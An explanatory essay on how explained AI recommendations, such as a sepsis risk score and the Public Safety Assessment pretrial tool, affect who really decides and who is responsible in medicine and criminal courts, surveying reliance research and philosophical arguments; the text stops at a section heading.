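# Explained AI recommendations in medicine and justice: effects on who decides and who answers

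## How decision tools recommend and explain, and what human agency means here

A decision support tool is software that informs a decision which a person formally makes. Hospitals use these tools to estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease or get worse. Courts, mostly in the United States, use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again while awaiting trial. Some tools are neural networks with millions of internal values, while others are points scores short enough to fit on an index card. Many tools give the clinician or judge an explanation along with the output. Here, an explanation means any information offered as the reason for the output, such as a list of the factors that counted most, a coloured patch on a brain scan, or a paragraph of written reasoning.

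Much of the case for explanations rests on the idea that they keep the decision human. In *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, Hildt (2025) reasons that users who do not know how a model arrived at its output can decide only whether to rely on it, whereas an explanation gives them grounds for their own judgement. Those grounds vary a good deal from tool to tool, as one example from a hospital and one from a courtroom show.

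### A sepsis score, from blood test to bedside

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors find it hard to recognise early. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the US company Prenosis, estimates the risk that a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. The US medical device regulator, the FDA (2024), authorised it for use in hospital and emergency patients after a clinician has suspected sepsis and ordered a blood culture.

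The software takes up to 22 values from the patient's electronic record. According to Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a summary of the regulatory file, these are demographic details, vital signs, laboratory results and biomarkers, which the software feeds into a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the breathing rate is above a certain value, that ends in an estimate. The forest combines the 1,000 estimates into one. Calibration then adjusts the result so that, for example, roughly 30% of patients with a score of 30% have sepsis. Finally, the software assigns the patient to one of four risk categories.

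The clinician sees more than the category. The trade magazine Clinical Lab Products' *Software for Rapid Sepsis Diagnosis Gets FDA De Novo Marketing Authorization* describes a display of how each of the patient's values entered the score. The method behind it, SHAP, takes the gap between this patient's score and the average score and shares it out among the inputs. To find the share of one input, it compares the model's output with and without that input's actual value, across combinations of the other inputs, and averages the differences. The shares then add up:

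score = average score + share of input 1 + share of input 2 + … + share of input 22

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average score is 25% and this patient's is 55%. The display might show that a blood marker of infection added 18 points, fast breathing 10 and low blood pressure 6, while the other inputs together subtracted 4. The doctor, rather than the software, then decides whether to start antibiotics, order more tests or wait, using this breakdown alongside the examination and other tests. The FDA order requires a label stating that the output should not be the sole basis for judging whether a patient has sepsis. It also lists over-reliance on the device as a health risk, to be addressed through user testing, labelling and a requirement that the screen show the information needed to interpret the output.

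### A pretrial score, from arrest record to hearing

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which researchers have also tested in a randomised trial in court, is a much simpler tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) observe in *Man and Machine* that most risk assessment instruments in criminal justice use classical statistics, though the word "AI" may suggest otherwise. The PSA's developers at the foundation Arnold Ventures assembled 746,525 cases from more than 300 US jurisdictions, tested hundreds of possible risk factors and kept nine (*Examining the Predictive Validity of the Public Safety Assessment*).

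The weights come from logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. If *p* is the probability of, say, a missed hearing, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the method fits an equation of the form

log(odds) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each *x* records a fact about the defendant. Raising *e* to the power b₁ gives the odds ratio for the first fact: the number by which it multiplies the odds. A fact sheet by Stanford Law School (2019) quotes Lowenkamp, a researcher on the tool, as saying that the developers based the weights on these odds ratios and rounded them to make scoring easier. Odds ratios multiply, while PSA points add, so the finished score is a simplification of the statistics behind it. The simplification is nevertheless the entire tool. Nothing more complicated runs underneath.

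The full points tables are public in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), so anyone can work through a case. Suppose a defendant is 21 and under arrest for theft, with another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date in the past two years. The defendant has no felony or violent convictions, no older missed court dates and no past sentence to incarceration.

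| Fact | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger | not counted | 2 | not counted |
| Current offence not violent | not counted | not counted | 0 |
| Pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed date in past two years | 2 | 1 | not counted |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result for the court | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 5 on a scale of 1 to 6 | no violence flag |

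A defence lawyer can check by hand how each factor affects the scores. If the defendant were 23, the new-arrest total would drop to 5 points and the score to 4. Without the pending charge, the new-arrest score would fall to 3, but the score for missing court would stay at 4 because 3 and 4 points both convert to a score of 4.

Software calculates the PSA scores. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits scoring by hand, to avoid arithmetic errors, and requires courts to report the results for all nine factors and keep the three scores separate. Each locality also writes a Release Conditions Matrix, which the organization's *How the PSA Works* describes as a local policy matching scores to conditions of release. Software such as the *PSA Scoring App* applies the matrix and prepares the report for the hearing. The judge therefore receives both the scores and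 the release conditions matched to them, but the nine factors explain only the scores. They show why a defendant scored 5, for instance, but whether a 5 should lead to weekly reporting to an officer is a local policy choice that statistics can't settle.

The judge then decides, with information that the tool lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as f(X), a function of the recorded facts X, and the judge's as g(X, U, ε). U stands for things the record omits, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε for noise such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. Access to U is a good reason to let judges depart from the score, but their departures may also reflect noise. The tools make plenty of errors for judges to catch. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73 across six pretrial instruments, including the PSA. AUC is roughly the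 chance that an instrument gives a higher risk score to a random person who went on to fail than to a random person who did not, so a coin toss would score 0.5.

The PSA, used with its matrix, is an example of what Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calls recommendation-driven support. The tool recommends one option, usually with reasons, and the person accepts or rejects it. Miller thinks that recommendations take control away from people and prefers hypothesis-driven support, or evaluative AI, which provides evidence for and against the options the person is considering without recommending one. The sepsis score is somewhere between the two, because it gives a level of risk but doesn't recommend a treatment.

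### What the different explanations describe

The PSA is an interpretable model, meaning it is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. Hildt classes linear and logistic regression, decision trees and rule-based systems as interpretable, and distinguishes them from post hoc methods, which explain a complex model after the fact, typically by approximating it. The difference matters to anyone checking a tool's work, because the explanation is the same as the calculation only when the model is interpretable.

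A list of weighted factors may or may not show how a model reached its result. It does for a points score, because the weights are the model. In a forest of a thousand decision trees, the SHAP values add up to the right total but don't show how the trees computed it. A doctor who reads "+18" beside a blood marker cannot infer that a normal value would have lowered the score by 18 points, because in a tree the effect of one value depends on the others.

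Image heat maps colour the regions that mattered most to a classification. Hildt gives the example of a study in which Shad and colleagues trained three neural networks to sort brain scans into four stages, from no dementia to moderate dementia. Each network classified more than 82% of the test scans correctly. The researchers then applied LIME, which varies the input around one case and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output. LIME marked partly different brain regions for each network. The networks may have relied on different evidence, or LIME's simple models may have fitted badly. A neurologist who sees only one heat map cannot tell which, and would not know that another network of similar accuracy had produced a different map.

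A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for one answer rather than another. For example, a diagnostic tool might favour pneumonia over a blood clot in the lung because of fever and a shadow on the X-ray. The PSA provides exact contrasts without further analysis, such as that a defendant scores 5 rather than 4 because of age. With an opaque model, software can search for a change of input that would flip the answer, and rerunning the model will confirm that it does, but this doesn't reveal how the model works inside. Miller adds that contrastive explanations give only the evidence that supports the tool's answer and counts against its rivals.

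Similar past cases are a more familiar kind of reason, at least to doctors and lawyers. A skin-lesion tool might show the five most similar photographs on file, four of them confirmed melanomas. If the tool uses k-nearest neighbours, it finds the closest stored cases and takes their majority label, so it calculated its answer from those five photographs. The screen could look identical if a neural network classified the lesion and a separate search fetched the photographs, but the answer would not then have been calculated from them.

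The newest kind of explanation is reasoning written by a language model. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, prompted GPT-5.1 to act as an experienced German car appraiser, judge whether the asking price in a used-car listing was reasonable, and add a short explanation. The model wrote both the verdict and the explanation, but nothing in the procedure tied the stated reasons to the computation that produced the verdict. It is therefore safer to treat such text as accompanying the verdict than as a record of how the model reached it. The explanation may still be a good argument, and a reader can check it against the car, but checking whether it reflects the model's computation is harder.

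### Three senses of being in control

Official documents on both tools state that a human decides. The Arnold Foundation's *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* describes the PSA as only one consideration and states that the final decision always belongs to a judge. This is formal authority, the legal or institutional right to make the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole distinguish this right from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In their theory, real authority depends on who holds the information. A manager who must approve every proposal but knows only what a subordinate reports has formal authority and little real authority.

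With decision tools, effective authority is a person's actual influence over the outcome. A person has it if the decision would have differed had they judged differently. Agreement with the tool does not show whether they have it. One judge may read the file, reach a view and find that the matrix recommends the same thing, while another signs whatever the matrix produces, and their records will match until the tool errs. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a study of AI assistants that act for their users, makes the related point that keeping the final choice over something an AI has generated is not enough to establish control over the action that follows.

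Effective authority is not always worth having. Hildt describes a randomised trial in which software monitored Danish emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher to suspected cardiac arrests without giving a reason. The software recognised more cases than the dispatchers did, and faster. Yet dispatchers who received the alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers who didn't. They had kept control in every sense, but with no detectable benefit to callers. Hildt thinks the missing explanations and the many false alarms may have contributed, but no study has examined the dispatchers' reasons.

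The sense of agency is a person's own feeling of being the author of a decision. *Rethinking personhood and agency* stresses that this feeling is fallible, because people can feel in control when they are not and can fail to feel in control when they are. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, produced something close to the first case in the laboratory. Participants pressed an arrow key to avoid a cloud of moving dots. They chose the arrow on half the trials, and the computer imposed one on the other half. A tone followed the key press, and participants estimated the delay. People tend to perceive a shorter gap between a voluntary act and its effect, so psychologists treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. When the computer displayed its confidence in each option, the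 estimates were similar for free and imposed choices. Without that display, participants underestimated the delay by about 156 milliseconds when the computer chose and 121 when they chose themselves, so the measure indicated a stronger sense of agency when they had no choice. This was a dot task with 34 people in the analysis, and Vantrepotte and colleagues suspect that the measure partly tracks effort.

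Other findings suggest the opposite. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) cites work in which heavy computer assistance lowered people's sense of agency while helping them reach their goals. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), participants who accepted more wrong advice reported slightly less autonomy (a correlation of −0.15, or about 2% of the variation). Clinicians' and judges' reports of feeling in charge are therefore poor evidence that they are in charge.

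### Reliance, and why accuracy cannot show who decides

Researchers usually study how people act on a tool's advice. Over-reliance means accepting the advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. An override is any decision that departs from the recommendation, whether or not that decision is wise. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and overlook evidence against it, is one of several causes of over-reliance. A doctor with forty seconds per patient, for example, may accept a wrong recommendation simply for lack of time to check it. The aim is to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) and much other work call appropriate reliance.

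These definitions grade each decision by its outcome, and Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, concedes that this can be unfair. Following a highly reliable tool may be sensible even when it fails. Two loan applicants with identical profiles may get identical recommendations, and then one repays and the other defaults. Risk scores have this problem throughout, because a missed hearing by a defendant with a low score does not prove the score was wrong.

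In an invented example, a tool gives the right advice in 80 of 100 cases. Each decision has two options, so overriding wrong advice gives the right answer, and vice versa. A clinician accepts 90% of the right advice and overrides 40% of the wrong advice. After the developers add an explanation that makes the advice more persuasive, the clinician accepts 95% of the right advice and overrides 35% of the wrong advice.

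| Out of 100 cases | Plain advice | Explained advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 72 | 76 |
| Right advice overridden | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 12 | 13 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 8 | 7 |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 8 = 80 | 76 + 7 = 83 |

Accuracy rises by three points while the clinician catches fewer of the tool's errors. The reason is plain from the formula

accuracy = 0.8 × (share of right advice accepted) + 0.2 × (share of wrong advice overridden)

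in which the first share weighs four times as much as the second. The clinician has also become no better at telling good advice from bad. Acceptance of right advice went from 90% to 95% and acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 65%, so the gap between them is 30 points before and after. All that the explanation did was to push acceptance up by the same amount everywhere, and with any tool that is right more than half the time, that alone improves the total.

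In the first column, the clinician overrode the tool 16 times and made 80 correct decisions, the same number as if they had accepted every recommendation unread. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't distinguish between the two. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) works out the general theory and shows that the acceptance rate alone is just as uninformative. If a tool is right 7 times in 10 and a person accepts 7 of its 10 recommendations, final accuracy can be 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%, depending on which three the person rejects. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise separates how often people follow advice from how well they tell cases apart.

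The car-price experiment by Mishra and colleagues resembles the invented case. They recruited 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, and fixed the tool's accuracy at 75%. Participants decided correctly 61.8% of the time with plain advice, and 66.9% of the time when the tool gave separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, each with its own explanation. Acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while overriding of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, though the differences on wrong advice across the four versions of the display could have been due to chance. Explanations alone had a smaller effect: acceptance of right advice rose from 69.9% to 74.6%, and overriding of wrong advice moved from 40.0% to 37.7%, too little to count as a change. Even the best group did worse than the tool alone. The participants were lay people with little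 at stake, so the percentages can't be applied to doctors, but the pattern matches what the arithmetic predicts.

Reporting the two kinds of reliance separately can reveal behavior that a single accuracy figure would hide. In a dermatology task described in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), participants averaged only 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 for taking up helpful advice and 0.85 for resisting misleading advice, which means they mostly ignored the tool. Misleading advice still cut their accuracy from 51% to 44%.

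Even the full four-way count shows only what people did with the advice, while effective authority concerns what they would have done without it. Some experiments therefore ask for the person's own answer before revealing the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may then stick to their first answer, and that in many real settings nobody makes an independent decision before the tool's output arrives. Courts are harder to study. If a judge detains a defendant whom the PSA rated a low risk, the override is on record, but no one can observe whether the defendant would have returned for the hearing. Overall accuracy also doesn't help when the outcome is rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

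## Arguments about whether explanation keeps the human responsible

People can change an outcome without deserving blame for it. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of someone who turns on a light and unforeseeably electrocutes a neighbour. Some philosophers worry that doctors and judges who use decision tools are in a similar position, because they make the final decision but cannot know what they are doing when they follow or overrule the tool. The usual remedy is to have the tool explain its recommendations. Other philosophers consider these explanations unreliable, or unnecessary when a tool is accurate enough, and one line of argument implies that the human should have less say.

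### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) introduced the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a learning machine causes harm and no person meets the conditions for blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divided it into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) apply the idea to medicine in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*.

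An invented case shows all four. Suppose a tool gives a patient with sepsis a low risk score, and the doctor sends the patient home to what proves a fatal illness. If the developers tested the tool properly and the doctor had good grounds to trust it, perhaps nobody is culpable. The doctor may be unable to justify the decision to the family, which is a gap in moral accountability, and the hospital may be unable to justify it to a public inquiry. Active responsibility can weaken before any of this happens, because doctors who rely on the score may find it harder to meet the standards of their profession. An explanation produced after the death could help the hospital answer the family and the inquiry, but it could not make the doctor culpable, because culpability depends on what the doctor could have known at the time.

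Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, mentions philosophers who doubt that responsibility is ever really absent in such cases, but adds that an opaque tool makes a mistake harder to account for either way. Baum and colleagues give two reasons for wanting someone to blame. The first is that people who expect blame take more care. The second is that the victim of a decision many people helped to produce, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, has a claim to have somebody admit the wrong and make amends.

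### Responsibility requires the tool's reasons

From there, Baum and colleagues reason as follows.

1. When a serious decision wrongs someone, there should be a person who can properly take the blame.
2. Developers and buyers often cannot, because they could not have foreseen the particular error. A human who makes the final decision is a better candidate.
3. People are directly responsible for a decision only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the description that matters morally.
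4. Someone who lacks the tool's reasons is often not in that position.
5. So the human who decides needs the tool's reasons.

Their main case comes from hiring, though a medical diagnosis would work as well. Herbert, a personnel manager, has read the applications and put April, a Black woman, among his top three. She has excellent grades from Yale, relevant experience and a foreign language, which are good but not conclusive reasons to choose her. The hiring tool, which a trustworthy body has accredited, leaves April off its list of three and gives no reasons. It may be biased against Black women, or it may have found a pattern that Herbert missed, that applicants with April's combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whether he drops April or keeps her. He has effective authority, since April's prospects depend on what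 he does, but on this account he is not directly responsible for the decision, because he doesn't know whether rejecting her would be discrimination.

Baum and colleagues argue that a tool can improve Herbert's decisions only where the two disagree, which is where he most needs the reasons. They say it doesn't help to point out that people and tools usually agree, because a tool that only confirms what Herbert would have done anyway is pointless.

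Knowing the tool's reasons, Herbert could find out why his judgement differs from its recommendation. He may have misread April's work history, or he may weigh the same facts differently. In one variant of the story, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The tool counts the bribe against April, while Herbert, who values rich connections, counts it in her favour. The type of explanation matters here, because "Without the bribe, the tool would have recommended April" leaves open whether the bribe counts against her in itself or merely cancels the value of the degree.

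One objection is that Herbert could side with whichever of the two has been right more often. Baum and colleagues accept that this sometimes works, but reply that the two track records may be equally good or hard to establish. The strength of their reply depends on the setting. Hospitals can often check a sepsis score against what later happened to the patient, but courts never see what a detained defendant would have done if released, so they are closer to Herbert's position.

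A more awkward problem is that the reasons on the screen may not be the tool's actual reasons. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* cautions against requiring explanations of black-box models, because at present these explanations can only be constructed after the fact. Wrong reasons could leave Herbert worse off than no reasons, since he would then settle the disagreement with confidence. Baum and colleagues answer that people's accounts of their own reasons are approximations too, and that a simpler model is adequate for explaining the tool if its recommendations stay close to the tool's in similar cases.

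Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory of "meaningful human control" offers a rival account of what the human must know. As Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe it, the theory has two conditions. The whole system, including the people and rules around the software, must respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person in it must understand what the technology can really do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. A doctor might satisfy the second condition by knowing that a tool misses one sepsis case in ten and does badly with children, without knowing why it gave today's patient a low score. If such general knowledge is enough for responsibility, the case for explaining each output is much weaker.

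### Validated accuracy is enough

Holm's *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* uses the term "Validation View" for the position that clinicians may rely on general knowledge of this kind. Defenders of this view compare AI tools with drugs.

1. Doctors may prescribe a drug whose mechanism nobody understands, provided that proper trials have shown it to be safe and effective.
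2. Researchers can validate a decision support tool to the same standards.
3. Opacity matters no more in a tool than in a drug.
4. So clinicians may use the output of a validated tool without an explanation.

Alex John London, a leading defender of accuracy over explanation, observes that doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) quote and criticise London in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, criticise current methods of explaining AI. A heat map of a lung scan shows which area mattered but not what it was about that area, so doctors fill in the rest, probably with whatever they themselves find significant. Ghassemi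 and colleagues prefer thorough validation in many different populations.

Validation can require more than a good test score. As Buijsman describes their version of the view, Durán and Jongsma would reject a program that predicted criminality from photographs of faces, however well it scored, because expert knowledge gives no reason to think faces indicate criminality.

The weak point is the comparison with drugs, because a pill acts on the body whatever the doctor thinks of it, while a recommendation does nothing until someone responds to it. Buijsman cites experiments in which accurate tools did not produce accurate decisions. In one, people who judged on their own whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5% of the time. Others answered first and then saw advice from a tool that was right 86% of the time, but their final answers were right only 53.9% of the time, because they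 kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another, 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates and did worse with a tool that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate. They put less effort into the task with the better tool.

Defenders of validation can respond to these results by calling for trials that test clinician and tool together and measure patients' health. Such trials would not answer Holm's own objection. Suppose an opaque tool ranks the treatments for a patient with breast cancer and puts removal of both breasts first. The oncologist can report the tool's accuracy and the likely side effects, but not why the tool ranked this treatment above less drastic ones. Holm argues that a patient who is supposed to share in the decision needs to know why, since the best treatment depends partly on what the patient values. The ranking may already contain a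 trade-off between survival and quality of life, and no validation study can show that this patient would make the same one. The oncologist can explain the treatments from the ordinary medical literature, which is enough when the literature supports the ranking, but not when the ranking rests on a pattern that only the tool has found.

### High-stakes decisions should use only interpretable models

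Validation can also miss faults that anyone who saw how the model worked would notice. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a neural network for X-rays that had relied on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine, not the patient's condition. Such a network can lose much of its accuracy when a hospital buys new equipment. Rudin thinks even an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed this fault, but still wants courts and hospitals to stop using explained black boxes.

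1. An explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful to it. If it were, it could replace the black box.
2. People who decide about liberty or health need a faithful account, so that they can find errors and allow for what the model leaves out.
3. For these decisions, an interpretable model can usually be about as accurate.
4. So high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models.

A simpler model can make similar recommendations to the original and still explain them falsely. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because these are correlated with race in the data, a simple model could match the predictions fairly well with a rule based on race. It would then be false to explain that the software predicts an arrest because the defendant is Black. In Rudin's view, the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary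 US risk assessment instrument. It fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Holm points out that inexact models can still explain, as the ideal gas law does although no real gas obeys it exactly. But physicists know where the gas law breaks down, and Holm accepts that explanation methods do not yet meet the standard of validated scientific models.

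For the third premise, Rudin offers a model that a computer found by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of complexity. If λ is 0.01, the model gains another rule only if the rule cuts errors by at least one percentage point. The result has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A long form also invites slips. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, independently of one another, then 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, of the forms contain at least one mistake. And COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to add themselves and which, Rudin suspects, many do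 not know is missing.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin admits that good interpretable models take expertise and heavy computation to build. She also admits that companies can hardly charge for a model made of three public rules, and that an overly broad ban could drive them away from useful work. Simple models can also be inaccurate. Rudin warns that rounding the weights of a logistic regression, as the PSA's developers did to set its points, tends not to give accurate models.

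Medical images are the hardest case for the third premise. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* attributes many recent medical advances to opaque deep learning and argues that interpretable models are not guaranteed to match it. Rudin argues that developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, and Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, also considers interpretability by design to be the most promising response to opacity in medicine. Studies that Buijsman cites found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, so the question probably has to be settled separately for each task.

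The second premise has a different problem. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which simple models with few features could improve people's understanding but did not lead them to follow the advice more closely when that would have helped. The simple models also made people worse at correcting large mistakes. A defence lawyer with time to check a points score may still benefit more from an interpretable model than a judge who glances at the score.

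### The recommendation itself takes control

An interpretable model can still leave the judge with a single recommendation to accept or reject, and for Miller that is where the trouble starts. Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always announces a decision, however unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are inclined to do and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise, and never offers an answer. When Miller put the choice to more than 100 people at a talk, three preferred Bluster. The underlying argument runs:

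1. People decide well by forming hypotheses and looking for evidence for and against them.
2. A recommendation fixes their attention on one option, and they have no control over which option they receive feedback on.
3. Explaining the recommendation adds reasons to accept it, but no help in examining the alternatives on their merits.
4. So recommendations take control away from people, explained or not.

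The show of hands proves little, because people could like Prudence and still decide no better with such a friend. A study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph, which Miller cites, is more relevant. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. Trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Recommendation-driven support typically gives no evidence against its own recommendation.

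Miller finds the same fault in other remedies. An interpretable model makes the tool easier to understand, but the doctor still has to work out the alternatives and the trade-offs between them. A tool that delays its recommendation so that people think first still works like Bluster, Miller's imagined adviser who tells people what to decide.

If Miller is right, effective authority is harder to establish than it looks. A judge may decide a case on their own view of it, but if they saw the recommendation before forming that view, the recommendation may have shaped it.

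Miller concedes that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting an answer. Miller hopes people will engage with a tool that follows their own way of reasoning. But a tool that gives evidence without a recommendation withholds something useful. If an AI is right far more often than the person using it, its recommendation is the most valuable thing it could provide. Miller therefore limits the proposal to infrequent decisions of medium or high stakes, where an accountable person has time to explore. An emergency dispatcher, for example, lacks that time. Miller also allows that recommendations may work best for decisions made in bulk.

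### The person judged has a claim to reasons

Patients and defendants have claims of their own, which Buijsman gathers from several philosophers.

1. People whose important interests are at stake in a decision should be able to plead their case beforehand and contest mistakes afterwards.
2. They cannot do either properly without knowing the reasons for such decisions.
3. An accuracy rate is not a reason for a decision in an individual case.
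4. So whoever decides owes them reasons, whatever the accuracy.

Vredenburgh calls the interest at stake informed self-advocacy, and Lazar treats explanation as a condition of legitimate power. Both depart from the idea, which Buijsman traces to Rawls, that a trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. Meyerson and Mackenzie hold that defendants should have the chance to be heard even when the court would reach the right result without hearing them.

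The best reply, from *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, is that human reasoning is also opaque, and nobody demands to see its mechanism. Public institutions instead owe people good reasons for allowing a tool and opportunities to challenge it, and clinical trials, device regulators and professional standards can supply those. Buijsman answers that this lets people object to the tool in general but not to a mistake in their own case. Someone can accept every recorded fact and still dispute what the decision maker inferred from them.

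The argument applies more strongly to courts than to clinics. A court imposes its decision by force of law, while a patient can usually refuse treatment. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* notes that clinicians rarely count as political authorities. Doctor and patient also normally want the same outcome, whereas a defendant needs something to rebut because the prosecutor wants a different one. Wrongful detention before trial also seldom comes to light by itself, so a challenge from the defence may be the only way to find it.

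Even so, the need for reasons varies within medicine. The patient with breast cancer needs them to choose, but an unconscious patient in an emergency cannot use them. A hospital deciding who gets the last intensive care bed is more like a court, because it imposes a loss on someone who did not agree to it.

Buijsman proposes explaining the decision, not the tool. At one health insurer, software automatically pays claims with high scores and sends the rest to an employee, who examines them without its help. Anyone whose claim is rejected can therefore get the employee's actual reasons. A court could do the same by automatically releasing low-risk defendants and giving everyone else a hearing at which the judge sees no score. The judge would still know that the software had not cleared the defendant, and might hold that against them.

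### If the tool decides better, discretion does harm

In a passage that Hatherley and colleagues quote, London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". London also warns that preferring any less accurate option, including a human decision maker, puts patients at risk. Taken to its logical conclusion, this is an argument against discretion in both hospitals and courts.

1. Patients' health, defendants' liberty and public safety matter more than who makes the decision.
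2. On some tasks, a tool alone makes fewer errors than a person does, with or without its help.
3. On those tasks, human discretion adds more errors than it removes.
4. So keeping that discretion harms patients and defendants.

Simple algebra shows when the third premise holds. Let *a* be the tool's accuracy, *w* the share of wrong advice that the person overrides and *r* the share of right advice that the person overrides. With two options per decision, the person corrects a share (1 − *a*)*w* of all decisions and spoils a share *ar*, and so improves on the tool only if

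*w* / *r* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

If a tool is right 80% of the time, people must override its wrong advice at more than four times the rate they override its right advice to prevent more errors than they cause. The ratio must exceed nine if the tool is right 90% of the time, and nineteen if it is right 95% of the time. In the car-price experiment, the ratio had to exceed three, but the best group reached about 1.6.

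Hatherley and colleagues argue that London's phrase "lethal prejudice" may also apply to a preference for accurate black boxes that doctors distrust or misread, because accuracy helps patients only through what doctors and patients do with it. This reply is strong as long as doctors remain in charge, but weaker against removing them from the decision, because then no doctor can misread or ignore the output. Baum and colleagues concede that full automation may be permissible where stakes are very low or time is extremely short, even if it leaves a responsibility gap. Buijsman also grants that if an opaque tool produces better results, nobody can object to it on grounds of outcomes alone.

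The second premise is harder to establish for court decisions. A tool can be better than a judge at predicting missed hearings without being better at deciding whom to detain, because that decision also depends on how many missed hearings would have to be prevented to justify locking up one person who would have returned. The judge may also know something relevant that is not in the record.

### The factual claims behind the arguments

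Each argument combines a view about what matters with a claim about how people and tools behave.

| Argument | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Responsibility requires the tool's reasons | Explanations help people work out who is right when they disagree with a tool |
| Validated accuracy is enough | Results from trials carry over to new hospitals and to the people who use the tool there |
| Only interpretable models | Such models match black boxes on the task, and people catch more errors with them |
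| The recommendation takes control | Seeing a recommendation narrows the options people examine, even with an explanation |
| The person judged has a claim to reasons | Patients and defendants can use the reasons they receive to choose or to correct mistakes |
| Discretion does harm | When people override the tool, they are wrong more often than right |

The claim of the person judged depends least on its entry in the table, because people have a right to be heard even if the hearing changes nothing. The other arguments could hold for one task and fail for another. For example, if explanations made doctors good enough at choosing which advice to reject, that would both support Baum and colleagues and remove the case against discretion. If explanations only made people accept more advice of every kind, Herbert would be no better able to tell whether he or the tool was right about April.

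## Experiments with clinicians who receive explained advice

Researchers test whether explanations help clinicians choose which advice to reject by showing them cases with a known diagnosis, giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. Comparing clinicians who receive advice with those who receive none measures the effect of everything the tool displays. Mixing right and wrong advice measures how closely clinicians follow it. To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers must give all clinicians equally good advice and show the reasons to only some of them, which several well-known studies do not do.

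### Wrong suggestions without reasons

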